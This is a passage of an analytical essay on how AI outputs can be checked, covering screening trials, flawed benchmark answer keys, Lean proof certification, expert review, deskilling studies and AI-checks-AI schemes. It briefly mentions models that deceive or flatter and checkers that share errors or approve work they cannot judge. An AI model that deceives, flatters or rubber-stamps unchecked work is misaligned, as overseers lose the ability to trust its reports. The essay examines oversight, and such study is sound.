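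The contest depends on experts throughout, since measuring one protein can take a laboratory months or years. But the experts supply measurements rather than opinions about whether a prediction looks right, so a biologist who disliked AlphaFold2 would have had to give it the same score. The people running the test still have to be trustworthy, as Ortmann requires.

The measurements can also be wrong. After the 2020 contest, the organisers gave AlphaFold2's predictions for seven unsolved proteins to the laboratories struggling to solve them. *Computational models in the service of X-ray and cryo-electron microscopy structure determination* (Kryshtafovych and colleagues, 2021) reports that the predictions helped to solve four, and also improved a structure that a laboratory had considered solved. Researchers can use a program's predictions to correct the measurements used to grade it if they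 can check which fits the raw data better.

AlphaFold2 has since predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, hundreds of times as many as laboratories have measured. Biologists therefore accept nearly all of its predictions based on its record with other proteins. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger et al., 2024) compared some of these predictions with new measurements. Most matched closely, but even some that AlphaFold2 rated as very reliable were wrong about the overall shape or the details.

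In medicine, testers can sometimes check a diagnosis by waiting to see whether the disease appears. Gommers and colleagues (2026) report a Swedish trial of AI-supported breast screening with about 106,000 women. For half of the women, two radiologists read the mammograms, as usual. For the other half, an AI system rated each mammogram's risk and marked suspicious areas, and one or two radiologists made the decision. Radiologists using AI found 80.5% of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for those without it, with no increase in false alarms.

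To calculate those percentages, the researchers had to know about the cancers that screening missed. They counted "interval cancers", which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due. If they had compared the AI only with the radiologists, a tumour that both overlooked would have counted as a correct result. Interval cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, though a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

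This standard still depends on experts, because pathologists examine the biopsies, and they don't always agree even with their own earlier readings. Some small cancers would never have harmed the patient, but finding one counts as a success in the figures, and waiting can't reveal the error. The trial began in 2021, so the version of the AI it tested was about five years old by the time the full results came out.

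### When the answer key is wrong

When nobody can measure the correct answer or wait for it to emerge, testers usually ask experts to supply it. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, observed managers at a major American hospital as they evaluated five AI tools. All five had scored well against labels from qualified experts, but none met the hospital's expectations when staff tried them.

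The managers eventually began to question the labels. Experts had recorded every verdict as if it were certain, though many cases were not. In daily work, a radiologist who isn't sure about a shadow can look up the patient's history or ask a colleague, but someone labelling a thousand images for a software company may just have to choose. A tool that reproduces all those choices, including the guesses, will get a perfect score.

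Answer keys in tests of general knowledge have similar faults. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema and colleagues (2024) had people check 5,700 questions from MMLU, one of the most widely used tests of language models. They estimated that 6.5% of the test's questions contained an error, such as a wrong answer or unclear wording. Of the virology questions they examined, 57% contained an error.

The research organisation FutureHouse (2025) examined Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions that experts wrote to be too hard for the models of the time. It estimated that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers to the chemistry and biology questions. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The official answer was oganesson, but scientists have made only a few atoms of it, and it is probably not a gas.

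The way the exam's makers chose the questions may have made this worse. They kept only those that leading models had failed, and a model that answers correctly will "fail" a question with a wrong key. Suppose that experts get the key wrong on 5% of the questions they propose, and that models get 80% of the others right. Of every 100 questions, the models then fail all 5 with bad keys and 19 with good ones, so bad keys make up

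5 / (5 + 19) ≈ 21%

of the questions that remain. If the models get 95% of the soundly keyed questions right, the share rises to 51%. In other words, the better a model becomes, the more of its apparent mistakes are mistakes by the experts who wrote the test.

Human experts are still needed. When FutureHouse used an AI system to search the literature for contradictions, human specialists reviewed a sample of its verdicts. But expert judgment works best as a standard while experts are clearly more accurate than the system they are grading. Once they aren't, each disagreement needs a separate investigation.

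### What a proof checker can settle

Formal proof checking seems to avoid all these problems. Mathematicians can write a definition, a theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel confirms that every step follows from earlier ones. It applies the same rules regardless of the author's reputation or the proof's length.

Human referees get tired, and some proofs are too long for them. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, had about 250 pages and three gigabytes of computation when he announced it. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) reports that after years of work, the referees said they were only "99% certain". Hales then led a project to write the whole proof in a form that a computer could check, and it was finished in 2014.

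In November 2026 the same kind of check took about a day. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, had been open since 1859. On 20 November Levent Alpöge released a proof, written with Claude, as more than 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note. He wrote in the note that he had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the argument. Dozens of people rebuilt the proof on their own computers, and several independently written kernels accepted it. The next day the organisations behind Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the result.

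Using different kernels matters because Lean had a bug earlier in the year that could have let a false proof through. Kernels written by different people are unlikely to share a bug, and two of them come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false result. This makes checking a proof with several kernels much more reliable than getting a second opinion from a doctor who trained at the same school as the first.

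So mathematicians knew that the proof was correct before anyone, including the person who released it, could fully explain it. Koskinen's worry about opaque systems doesn't apply here, since the model produced a justification that anyone can at least check with a program. Heidari and Mohseni would call the result verified but not yet understood. By 25 November, others had cut the proof to about 113,000 lines and started to write explanations for human readers.

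Experts have little time to check proofs, and someone without a university post may never get their attention. Lean can help in such cases. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, submitted a long paper to a number theory journal that claimed to prove that no three-by-three magic square can consist of nine different square numbers. A reviewer declined to look for an error, saying that such papers nearly always contain one and that few number theorists would agree to search for it, and suggested that he write the proof in Lean. Fukui had never used Lean, but with AI agents doing most of the typing, he got far enough to find a claim that his paper had never proved.

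### Proving the wrong theorem

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement. It can't confirm that this statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a two-line example based on Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy

aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ

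when n is 3 or more. Buzzard's Lean version looks right but refers to "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero. It is therefore false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

That slip would do little harm, since nobody can prove a false statement and the failure would alert the author. A slip that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. Karazoupis (2026) deliberately constructed one in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. The Goldbach conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. To express that p + q equals n, someone might write that (p + q) − n is zero. But Lean's natural numbers don't go below zero, so Lean gives zero when the answer should be negative. The primes 3 and 3 then meet the condition for every even number from 6 upwards. For 20, for example, Lean evaluates 6 − 20 as 0.

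All six kernels in the test were right to accept the proof, because it does establish the statement as written. Adding more kernels would not change the result. It's the same problem as asking a chatbot the same question again, except that the kernels make no mistake.

A mathematician who knows Lean would spot either slip at once. Such slips are much harder to spot when the statement depends on a long chain of definitions. Buzzard mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, that needs more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's AI agents completed a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The definitions that give the theorem its meaning take up about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard hadn't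 met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

Buzzard thinks the strongest evidence that those definitions are right is that the proof exists. If one of the groups on the list were defined incorrectly, the list would probably be wrong, and the theorem couldn't be proved. This reasoning works for a complete list, where most mistakes make the theorem false, but it wouldn't have caught the fake Goldbach conjecture.

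Sometimes nobody intended the formal theorem to match the paper's main theorem. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems that had code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed that the two matched, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with checked code could easily assume they did.

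### What five physicists had to judge

Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists have used it successfully for decades, but nobody had shown that its quantum version is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Proving this is half of a Millennium Prize problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had proved it. The company gave the proof to a committee of five outside experts, chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross. The other members were Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov.

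A computer had already confirmed the steps of the proof. In the committee's statement of 3 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote that they were still checking whether the definitions and the statement of the problem matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the formal version agreed with the informal argument.

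Douglas and colleagues say in their statement of 25 November that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

To take a simplified case, a theorem would be too weak in this way if it proved only that some quantum theory obeys the axioms, the general rules that any reasonable quantum theory should obey. A theory in which particles never affect one another obeys them too, and mathematicians have long known how to construct one. The official description of the prize problem, which Jaffe wrote with Edward Witten, therefore also requires, among other things, that the theory behave at very short distances as physicists' calculations for Yang–Mills theory predict. Only someone who knows those calculations can tell whether a formal statement has captured that requirement.

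The Riemann hypothesis took a day to certify partly because experts had done this work in advance. Its formal statement had been in Mathlib for years, so its writers could not have adjusted it to suit Alpöge's proof. Nothing comparable existed for Yang–Mills theory. OpenAI's proof in September that the equations of fluid flow can break down under a smooth outside force was also harder to assess. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) found that twelve days after the release, nobody outside the company had publicly confirmed that the formal statements matched the prize problem, although anyone could read the code.

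The committee also concluded that OpenAI hadn't properly acknowledged the earlier work on which the construction rests. No proof checker can detect that, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who had the idea.

For the first weeks, nobody else could run even the mechanical check, because the committee withheld the proof while it worked. This frustrated many mathematicians, and the committee didn't announce the proof's release until 9 November (Lausson, 2026, *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*). The committee argued that a short delay was justified because its review had found something readers needed to know. But it accepted that the group applying such a policy shouldn't also set it, and on 25 November it released all of OpenAI's remaining material, marked as unassessed.

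The five eminent physicists turned part of their judgement into formal tests, which is a better record than most referees leave. Other specialists can now criticise those tests without repeating the whole review, and anyone can rerun them. The physicists could still share a mistaken assumption, and there was no answer key to compare their judgements with.

Checking one theorem this way also takes a lot of work. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that about half of OpenAI's 722 papers were unverified when they came out. According to *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), an AI reviewer working without a proof checker found substantial mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI preprints it examined. Assigning five experts to each of the 722 papers would require 3,610 reviewers, or the same five people working for many years.

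### Fields where only experts can recognise experts

The hardest fields to check are those the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls cognitive islands, where it takes expertise to evaluate an expert (*Cognitive islands and runaway echo chambers*, 2020). A field is an island if people without expertise have no test for it and it isn't connected to another field that has such a test. Theoretical physics isn't an island, because engineers use it to build things that visibly work. Morality and art are more plausible examples. When a critic overrates a novel, for instance, nothing fails in a way that non-experts can see.

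On an island, someone who needs advice has to use their own poor judgement to pick an adviser. Some philosophers conclude that expert advice there is useless to a beginner. Nguyen thinks beginners have some ways to find good experts but risk falling into a "runaway echo chamber". For example, a person with slightly bad taste picks a critic with slightly bad taste, learns from that critic, and becomes even more likely to pick bad critics. The person grows more confident at each step, which feels like progress.

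A chatbot could make this trap easier to fall into. Someone who asks several chatbots for moral advice will probably keep the one whose answers sound wisest to them. If that chatbot also adapts to its users, its advice and the user's moral views will grow more alike, with nothing outside the conversation to correct either. Human communities can do the same, as scholars who defended the divine right of kings did, but critics could at least read and attack their published work.

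Many practical questions are partly like this. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme had AI models decide closely divided appeals. Rerunning the models showed that they were inconsistent, but not which answer was right. A legal expert found no unsound analysis in the contradictory answers and couldn't settle which was right either. People could only judge the quality of the reasoning, which takes legal training each time.

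The advantages of AI help little in fields where only experts can judge the work. A tester could have a model give its opinion of 30,000 novels in an afternoon but would still need critics to judge those opinions. Trained critics would disagree with one another, and an outsider couldn't tell whether a critic who rejected the model's view was perceptive or old-fashioned. Human experts in these fields are also hard for outsiders to check. Their main advantage is that people who know the field argue with them in public, so a patient outsider can slowly learn to follow the argument.

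### Whether more checks can do without experts

Nguyen's second condition suggests that a field can get off an island by connecting to one that has a public test. Mathematicians were doing this in the sixteenth century. Fukui describes a contest in 1535 in which Niccolò Tartaglia solved all thirty problems that Antonio Fior had set, and Fior solved none of Tartaglia's. Tartaglia kept his method for solving cubic equations secret, but nobody needed it to check an answer. For example, anyone who can multiply can confirm that x = 2 solves x³ + 6x = 20.

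A proof checker extends that kind of test to arguments that used to need a specialist to check, and AI is making it much faster to use. Hales's project took more than ten years. In September 2026 Claude produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, and Axiom's agents took 24 days to formalize the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof fills about 15,000 pages. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP*=RE*, Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to check an important theorem in quantum computing in 63 days, correcting some conditions and error estimates in the published proof.

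The number of questions that people can settle without a specialist is growing, at least in mathematics, but experts may not have less to do. Lu and colleagues supervised their agents partly to prevent "statement drift", in which the formal statements gradually come to differ from the intended ones. Not everyone has the hardware to rerun a large check, either. When Buzzard tried to check the 13 million lines of the Fermat proof, his computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores.

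Experts' work on definitions can at least be reused. Once specialists have agreed on a formal definition and added it to Mathlib, every later theorem can build on it, as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis did. But this works only if somebody checked the definition. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (Guu, 2026) describes connecting two large libraries of formal mathematics to prove a famous result about symmetry. The project repeatedly raised the question of whether the statements expressed the intended mathematics, and whether they would still do so after the next update. If a library's maintainers change a definition, theorems that depend on it may still pass the kernel even though their meaning has changed.

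Guu calls the result of skipping this work "semantic debt". An AI agent writes a definition, the code passes the kernel's check, and other agents build on it before any mathematician has read it. A reader who can't inspect the definitions has to rely on the library's maintainers, much as Hardwig's layperson relies on a doctor. Guu thinks people will have to keep trusting the judgement of maintainers and expert communities.

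Outside mathematics, how widely checks can work without human experts depends on how often someone can state a question exactly or observe the answer. If hospitals recorded what happened to patients more routinely, testers could score a chatbot's predictions against those outcomes, as Metaculus does with forecasts, instead of against a doctor's opinion. A prediction that a patient's cough will be gone in two weeks is easy to score this way, but a recommendation to use one inhaler rather than another is much harder. A randomised trial can show which inhaler works better on average, but a doctor still has to judge whether this patient is enough like the people in the trial.

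## Whether the checking could continue with fewer human experts

A patient choosing between two inhalers needs a doctor who can judge whether a trial's results apply to her. If doctors hand more of this work to AI, fewer of them may be able to judge it well. People who worry about this argue roughly as follows:

1. Some checks on AI need human experts, either to supply the standard or to judge each answer.
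2. The more people rely on AI, the fewer experts there will be, or the less skilled they will become.
3. AI systems can't take over the checks that need experts.
4. So AI systems become harder to check as people come to trust them more.

Many fields clearly need experts for some checks. If doctors became worse at spotting an AI system's errors, they would report fewer of them, which would partly hide their loss of skill. Researchers have begun to test whether relying on AI erodes expertise and whether AI can replace it.

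### Doctors who got used to help

During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some hospitals use an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. The study covered only colonoscopies the doctors performed without AI, in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports that they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after. If AI caused the fall, it led doctors working without it to miss adenomas in about 60 more patients per thousand than before.

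It may not have, because nobody assigned patients at random and the two groups may have differed. The true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

In a newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted polyps of at least 5 millimetres, which doctors can record without waiting for a laboratory to confirm an adenoma.

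| Doctors | Without AI, before | With AI | Without AI, while still using it for other patients | Without AI, after giving it up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | – | 22.4% | – |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | – | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | – | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting gain or loss among either the inexperienced or the experienced doctors. For the experienced doctors, the plausible change in the odds of finding a polyp ranged from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. The best estimate from Poland was a 31% fall, so the Norwegian result is some evidence against a lasting loss of that size. The evidence about the inexperienced doctors is weaker because three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase,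 and because improvement with practice could mask a loss.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. But hospitals that adopt an AI system usually mean to keep it, so the doctors who are supposed to catch its mistakes will still be using it, as the Polish doctors were. Neither study tested whether doctors could catch those mistakes, only whether they could find growths unaided.

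A doctor can also keep a skill but fail to use it. In experiments by Jussupow and colleagues, both novices and experienced radiologists made more wrong diagnoses when an AI system gave them wrong advice than when they had no advice. Lange wants people to weigh an AI system's verdict alongside their own reasons, partly to preserve their expertise, but this works only if they form their own reasons.

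### Learning with AI at hand

Experienced doctors already have a skill they could lose. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether programmers acquire a new skill when AI helps them from the start. They recruited 52 people who knew the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several tasks at once. Everyone had 35 minutes to complete two exercises with Trio. Half, chosen at random, had a chatbot that could write the full solution. Then everyone took a quiz without AI.

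The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic's *AI assistance coding skills*, a summary of the study. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the chatbot. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a person needs to check a program that AI has written. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more about errors because it ran into more of them and had to fix them.

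Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the chatbot. Four participants who kept asking it to find and fix their errors averaged 24%, while two who let it write the code and then asked it how the code worked averaged 86%. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, rightly warns that such groups are too small to rely on. The participants also chose how to use the chatbot, so the better learners may simply have asked better questions. The quiz came straight after an hour's work, so it can't show what anyone would know after a year in the job.

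The results of longer studies are less discouraging. In a trial with about a thousand high-school students, an ordinary chatbot raised marks on maths practice by 48% but lowered marks on a later exam taken without AI by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice marks without harming exam results. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* describes research by Daniel Schwarcz in which law students who used AI to pull together legal materials did better when they later had to apply the rules without it. University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights* cautions that the tasks were more structured than much real legal work and that the effects of relying on AI for years are still unknown.

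Autor and colleagues ran a three-month experiment with practising patent lawyers. Under the registered plan, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, the lawyers drafted sections of patents and criticised existing drafts, and raters graded the results without knowing who had used AI. The newsletter The Signal reports that 133 lawyers took part, and that those who had been using AI still did better on a final test without it, by about a third of a standard deviation, which is enough to move an average lawyer above about 63% of the others. The gain came from the senior lawyers. Junior lawyers who had used AI did no better on average than juniors who hadn't, but more of their results were either good or poor. Autor and colleagues think AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others.

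If so, a profession needs a way to tell these juniors apart, and work done with AI won't reveal the difference. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, looked for such a difference among 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise for contests. Yao couldn't see who used AI, so he looked for signs it might leave, such as more problems solved at the first attempt and fewer quick retries. After ChatGPT came out, ordinary users who showed these signs more strongly improved slightly more slowly, by about 6% of the average gain. Yao found no clear slowdown among users who had reached elite contests that ban AI. Recent entrants whose signs had increased more before one of these contests tended to be on higher-scoring teams, though that result was of borderline significance.

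Yao infers that the contests admit people who used AI to practise and exclude those who used it to avoid practising. Needing fewer attempts is an uncertain sign of AI use, since programmers also need fewer as they improve. Still, the pattern suggests that a profession could let trainees use AI freely and then test them without it. Someone would have to supervise the tests, because in Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway.

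### What a whole field could lose

None of these studies measured a profession, and individuals often lose skills without harming the community they belong to. For example, few accountants can now do long division quickly, and accounting hasn't suffered. A community loses a check only when too few of its members can still carry it out or teach others to.

The average skill of the remaining experts is a poor guide to whether they could keep checking AI systems. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) gives an example in which people with two different learning histories are equally accurate without AI, at 68%, but catch different shares of the AI system's failures. Suppose a chatbot gets 10 of 100 diagnoses wrong. One group of doctors diagnoses about 68 of the 100 patients correctly, including eight of the ten the chatbot got wrong. Another group also diagnoses about 68 correctly,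 but only about one of those ten. The groups would get similar scores on an exam, but only the first would be much use for checking the chatbot.

A profession can also decline while every practising member stays as good as ever. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) therefore distinguishes between people using skills they already have and the next generation acquiring theirs. Suppose a field has 1,000 specialists, and each year 30 retire and only 10 trainees reach the old standard. After twenty years 600 specialists would remain, even though tests of working specialists would never have shown a decline in skill.

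Programming shows some signs of this. *Vibe Coding* describes a sharp decline in the short courses that prepare people for a first programming job, and the co-founder of one that closed blamed AI's effect on entry-level work. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) explains why employers may not step in. An employer that gives people work AI could do better bears the cost now, but those people may later take the skill they build to another employer, so each company can sensibly train fewer people than the industry needs.

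Chess is the best example of a community that kept its skill after machines overtook it. Yao cites research showing that training with chess computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players, while the very best neither gained nor lost. But players still did their own thinking, because the computer replaced their opponent and was banned from contests. People also enjoy watching humans play chess, and unaided mammogram reading would mostly lack a paying audience.

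To find out whether a field was losing its ability to check AI, researchers would need to test a random sample of its members without AI every few years, on cases that include known AI errors. They would also need to give newcomers the tests their predecessors passed. Marchal and colleagues warn that deskilling may take years to show and that AI may change too fast for long studies to stay relevant. In their worst case, people depend completely on AI systems for expertise in fields that humans can no longer follow.

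### Fixing a known fault and judging an idea

A loss of human experts would matter less if AI could do their part of the checking. Two results from August 2026 give mixed evidence on whether it can. Both concern alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic work as alignment researchers. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open-weight models, including deception and flattery. Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers.

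Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models can tell good research from bad by giving them 92 pairs of proposals for safety research and asking which of each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Guessing would give 50%, and with only 92 pairs, the model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%. When Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in November, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance.

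The agents in the first experiment had a score to aim at. If a model flatters users in 40% of test conversations and a new training method brings that down to 10%, the method works, at least on that test. An agent can try many methods and keep the best without being able to predict which will succeed. People had already done the part that needs judgement, which was noticing the failures and deciding how to measure them, so the word "well-characterized" in the title is an important limit.

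A research proposal has no such score. Its value may become clear only after years of work, or never if nobody funds it. *TASTE* therefore had to use experts' opinions as its reference answers, and those could be wrong. If a model disagreed with the experts, the test couldn't show whether the model had found something they missed. The test does show that these models can't yet replace the judgement people would lose if there were fewer experts.

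Shulman's plan is to validate rules of reasoning on questions with known answers and then apply them to harder ones. Success on the known questions is weak evidence of success on the harder ones, because the best AI researchers on measurable problems may be poor judges of unmeasured ones.

### When AI checks AI

Companies already use models to grade other models. If model B checks model A's diagnoses, someone has to know how often B misses an error. Model C could check B, but then someone has to know how often C misses errors, and so on for each model added.

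Models share many errors, and adding checkers doesn't remove the ones they all share. Suppose A gets 10% of diagnoses wrong and each checker catches 90% of the errors that reach it. If the models' errors were independent, one checker would leave 1% of diagnoses wrong and two would leave 0.1%. But if all the models share a fifth of A's errors, at least 2% of diagnoses stay wrong however many checkers anyone adds. To measure how many errors a checker catches, testers also need a set of A's errors that they identified without relying on B or anything that errs like B.

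*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper on how agents could hand tasks to one another, describes a chain of checks. When agent A gives B a task and B passes part of it to C, B checks C's work and sends A a signed record of the check. A then checks B's own work and the signatures. This makes it easier to find out who is liable when something goes wrong, but B could sign off on C's work without being competent to judge it.

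The paper also mentions paying several agents to check a result and rewarding those in the majority. This would deter an agent from cheating alone, but it would also penalise the one agent that was right when the others shared a mistake. Marchal and colleagues suggest calling in a third "verifier" agent when two trustworthy agents disagree, and keeping a record of its reasoning for audit. The verifier would not be called in when the two agents share an error, because they would not disagree.

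Human experts face a regress too, since the examiners who certify doctors were themselves certified by older examiners. This does little harm because what happens to patients can reveal errors that a whole generation of examiners shared, as it did with ulcers. AI checkers could also be tested against outside evidence. Forecasts can be compared with events, and proof checkers can verify proofs, but most questions can't be settled by either method.

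Checking everything else still depends on people, but AI could do nearly all of it while a small, well-trained group of humans checked samples of its work. Heidari and Mohseni think human checks would be less necessary in practice if people could confirm AI systems' reliability and aims without relying on those systems. They would still want people to understand science, for its own sake and so that societies can decide together what to pursue.

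### How small the human group could be

Routine work could need surprisingly little human checking. As with the 300 medical answers earlier, a doctor who grades 300 randomly chosen decisions by an AI checker and finds no mistakes can rule out an error rate above about 1%. The sample needn't grow if the checker handles a million decisions instead of a thousand. At five minutes per decision, the grading takes 25 hours. Repeating it for 50 medical specialities and ten new versions of the checker each year would take 12,500 hours, or about seven people's full-time work. Since no one masters 50 specialities, the work would be divided among 50 or more people, as a small part of each person's job.

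Independence falls more slowly than the number of experts. At the correlation found among fingerprint examiners, 100 experts are equivalent to about eight independent ones, and ten are equivalent to about five. A small panel also helps with harder judgements. If each person matches the experts' labels on research proposals 77% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of five will match them 92% of the time. A majority of five models that each match 60% of the time, also with independent errors, would match only 68% of the time.

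These calculations assume the group already knows what to look for. But correcting an error that a whole field shares often depends on one or two people who doubt what everyone else believes. If one specialist in 200 has such a doubt, a group of ten has about a 5% chance of including at least one of them, while a field of 1,000 almost certainly does. A company or government can also pressure ten people more easily than 1,000.

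A small group of good experts also has to be chosen from a large one. The contests that Yao studied could find excellent programmers because thousands of people had practised and tried to qualify. A profession that trained only ten people for ten posts would have to accept all of them, whatever their ability. A few dozen well-chosen experts per field might therefore be enough to catch AI graders' mistakes on familiar questions, but it would be unwise to rely on them to notice that the questions were wrong.

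### Verified and understood findings

AI may produce results faster than even a large number of experts can study them. Heidari and Mohseni propose tracking which findings are "verified" and which are also "understood". They call a finding verified if accepted methods, such as replication or a computer-checked proof, have confirmed it, and understood if members of the community can also explain it, defend it and argue against it. They treat the computer-checked results that OpenAI released in October 2026 as verified, but not as understood until mathematicians can explain them, criticise them and extend their methods.

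They propose four rules for the findings in between:

- A paper that reports a result found by AI states whether any human can explain why it holds.
- An argument that depends on a result nobody understands says so.
- Funders pay for the work of understanding such results, and universities give credit for it.
- That work starts with results whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, or on which many others depend.

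The second rule may be the most useful for checking. If a verified result is later found to rest on a bad definition, researchers can trace everything built on it. A field can also use the labels to measure roughly how much it depends on AI. If it verifies 1,000 results a year and people understand 200 of them, the share that people understand will fall towards a fifth.

Researchers would be tempted to claim more understanding than they have. Heidari and Mohseni answer that colleagues can expose a false claim by questioning the author in a talk or a review, whereas nobody can see whether someone used AI in private. For the same reason, they want doctoral students to defend their methods aloud and run analyses live. Beginners would do the skill-building parts of research without AI until they were competent at them.

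The obvious objection is that all this is slow. If AI could find a cure years sooner, patients could die waiting while researchers learn. Heidari and Mohseni wouldn't hold back a treatment that had worked in trials. In emergencies, they would even let AI do research that people don't understand, provided the stakes were exceptional, a democratic process approved it, the researchers disclosed it, and people studied the results afterwards. They admit that money spent on understanding a treatment that already works can't go towards finding another.

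### Paying to keep people in practice

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, proposes ways to preserve skill in ordinary work. AI systems would sometimes give people tasks that AI would otherwise have done, accepting "minor inefficiencies" so that people stay able to judge the results. Experts who judge an AI system's work would have to write down their reasons or list the ways it might fail. For junior staff, the system would track each person's progress, pick tasks just beyond their ability, and withdraw its help as they improved.

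Marchal and colleagues also want governments and private funders to support academics, librarians, journalists and others who produce knowledge without depending on AI. They propose "knowledge sanctuaries", protected collections of scientific, historical and cultural material that people have vetted. Future testers could compare AI systems' claims with this material. A sanctuary would preserve what experts believed, including their mistakes, but not the ability to judge a new case.

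Nobody has yet shown that these measures work, and "minor" may understate the harm. In the Norwegian trial, inexperienced doctors found polyps in 39.5% of patients with AI and 31.9% before they had it. If a clinic made them do one colonoscopy in ten without AI, they would find polyps in about eight fewer patients per thousand. Those patients' polyps would be missed for the sake of the doctors' training, probably without the patients knowing it.

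A less demanding method works for many tasks. A trainee radiologist can record a reading of a scan before seeing the AI system's, then compare the two. The patient still benefits from the AI, and the hospital learns which of the AI's errors the trainee can catch. This takes little of the trainee's time for one scan, but the total across a whole hospital is considerable.

Competition makes it hard for organizations to keep their experts practicing without AI. A hospital or software company that skips this practice will be cheaper and faster for years before anyone notices a difference in its staff's skills. *Intelligent AI Delegation* predicts the same problem with safety checks and calls for mandatory minimum standards for all competitors. Professional bodies could set a minimum for skill by requiring doctors to pass a supervised test without AI every few years, much as airlines test pilots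 in simulators.
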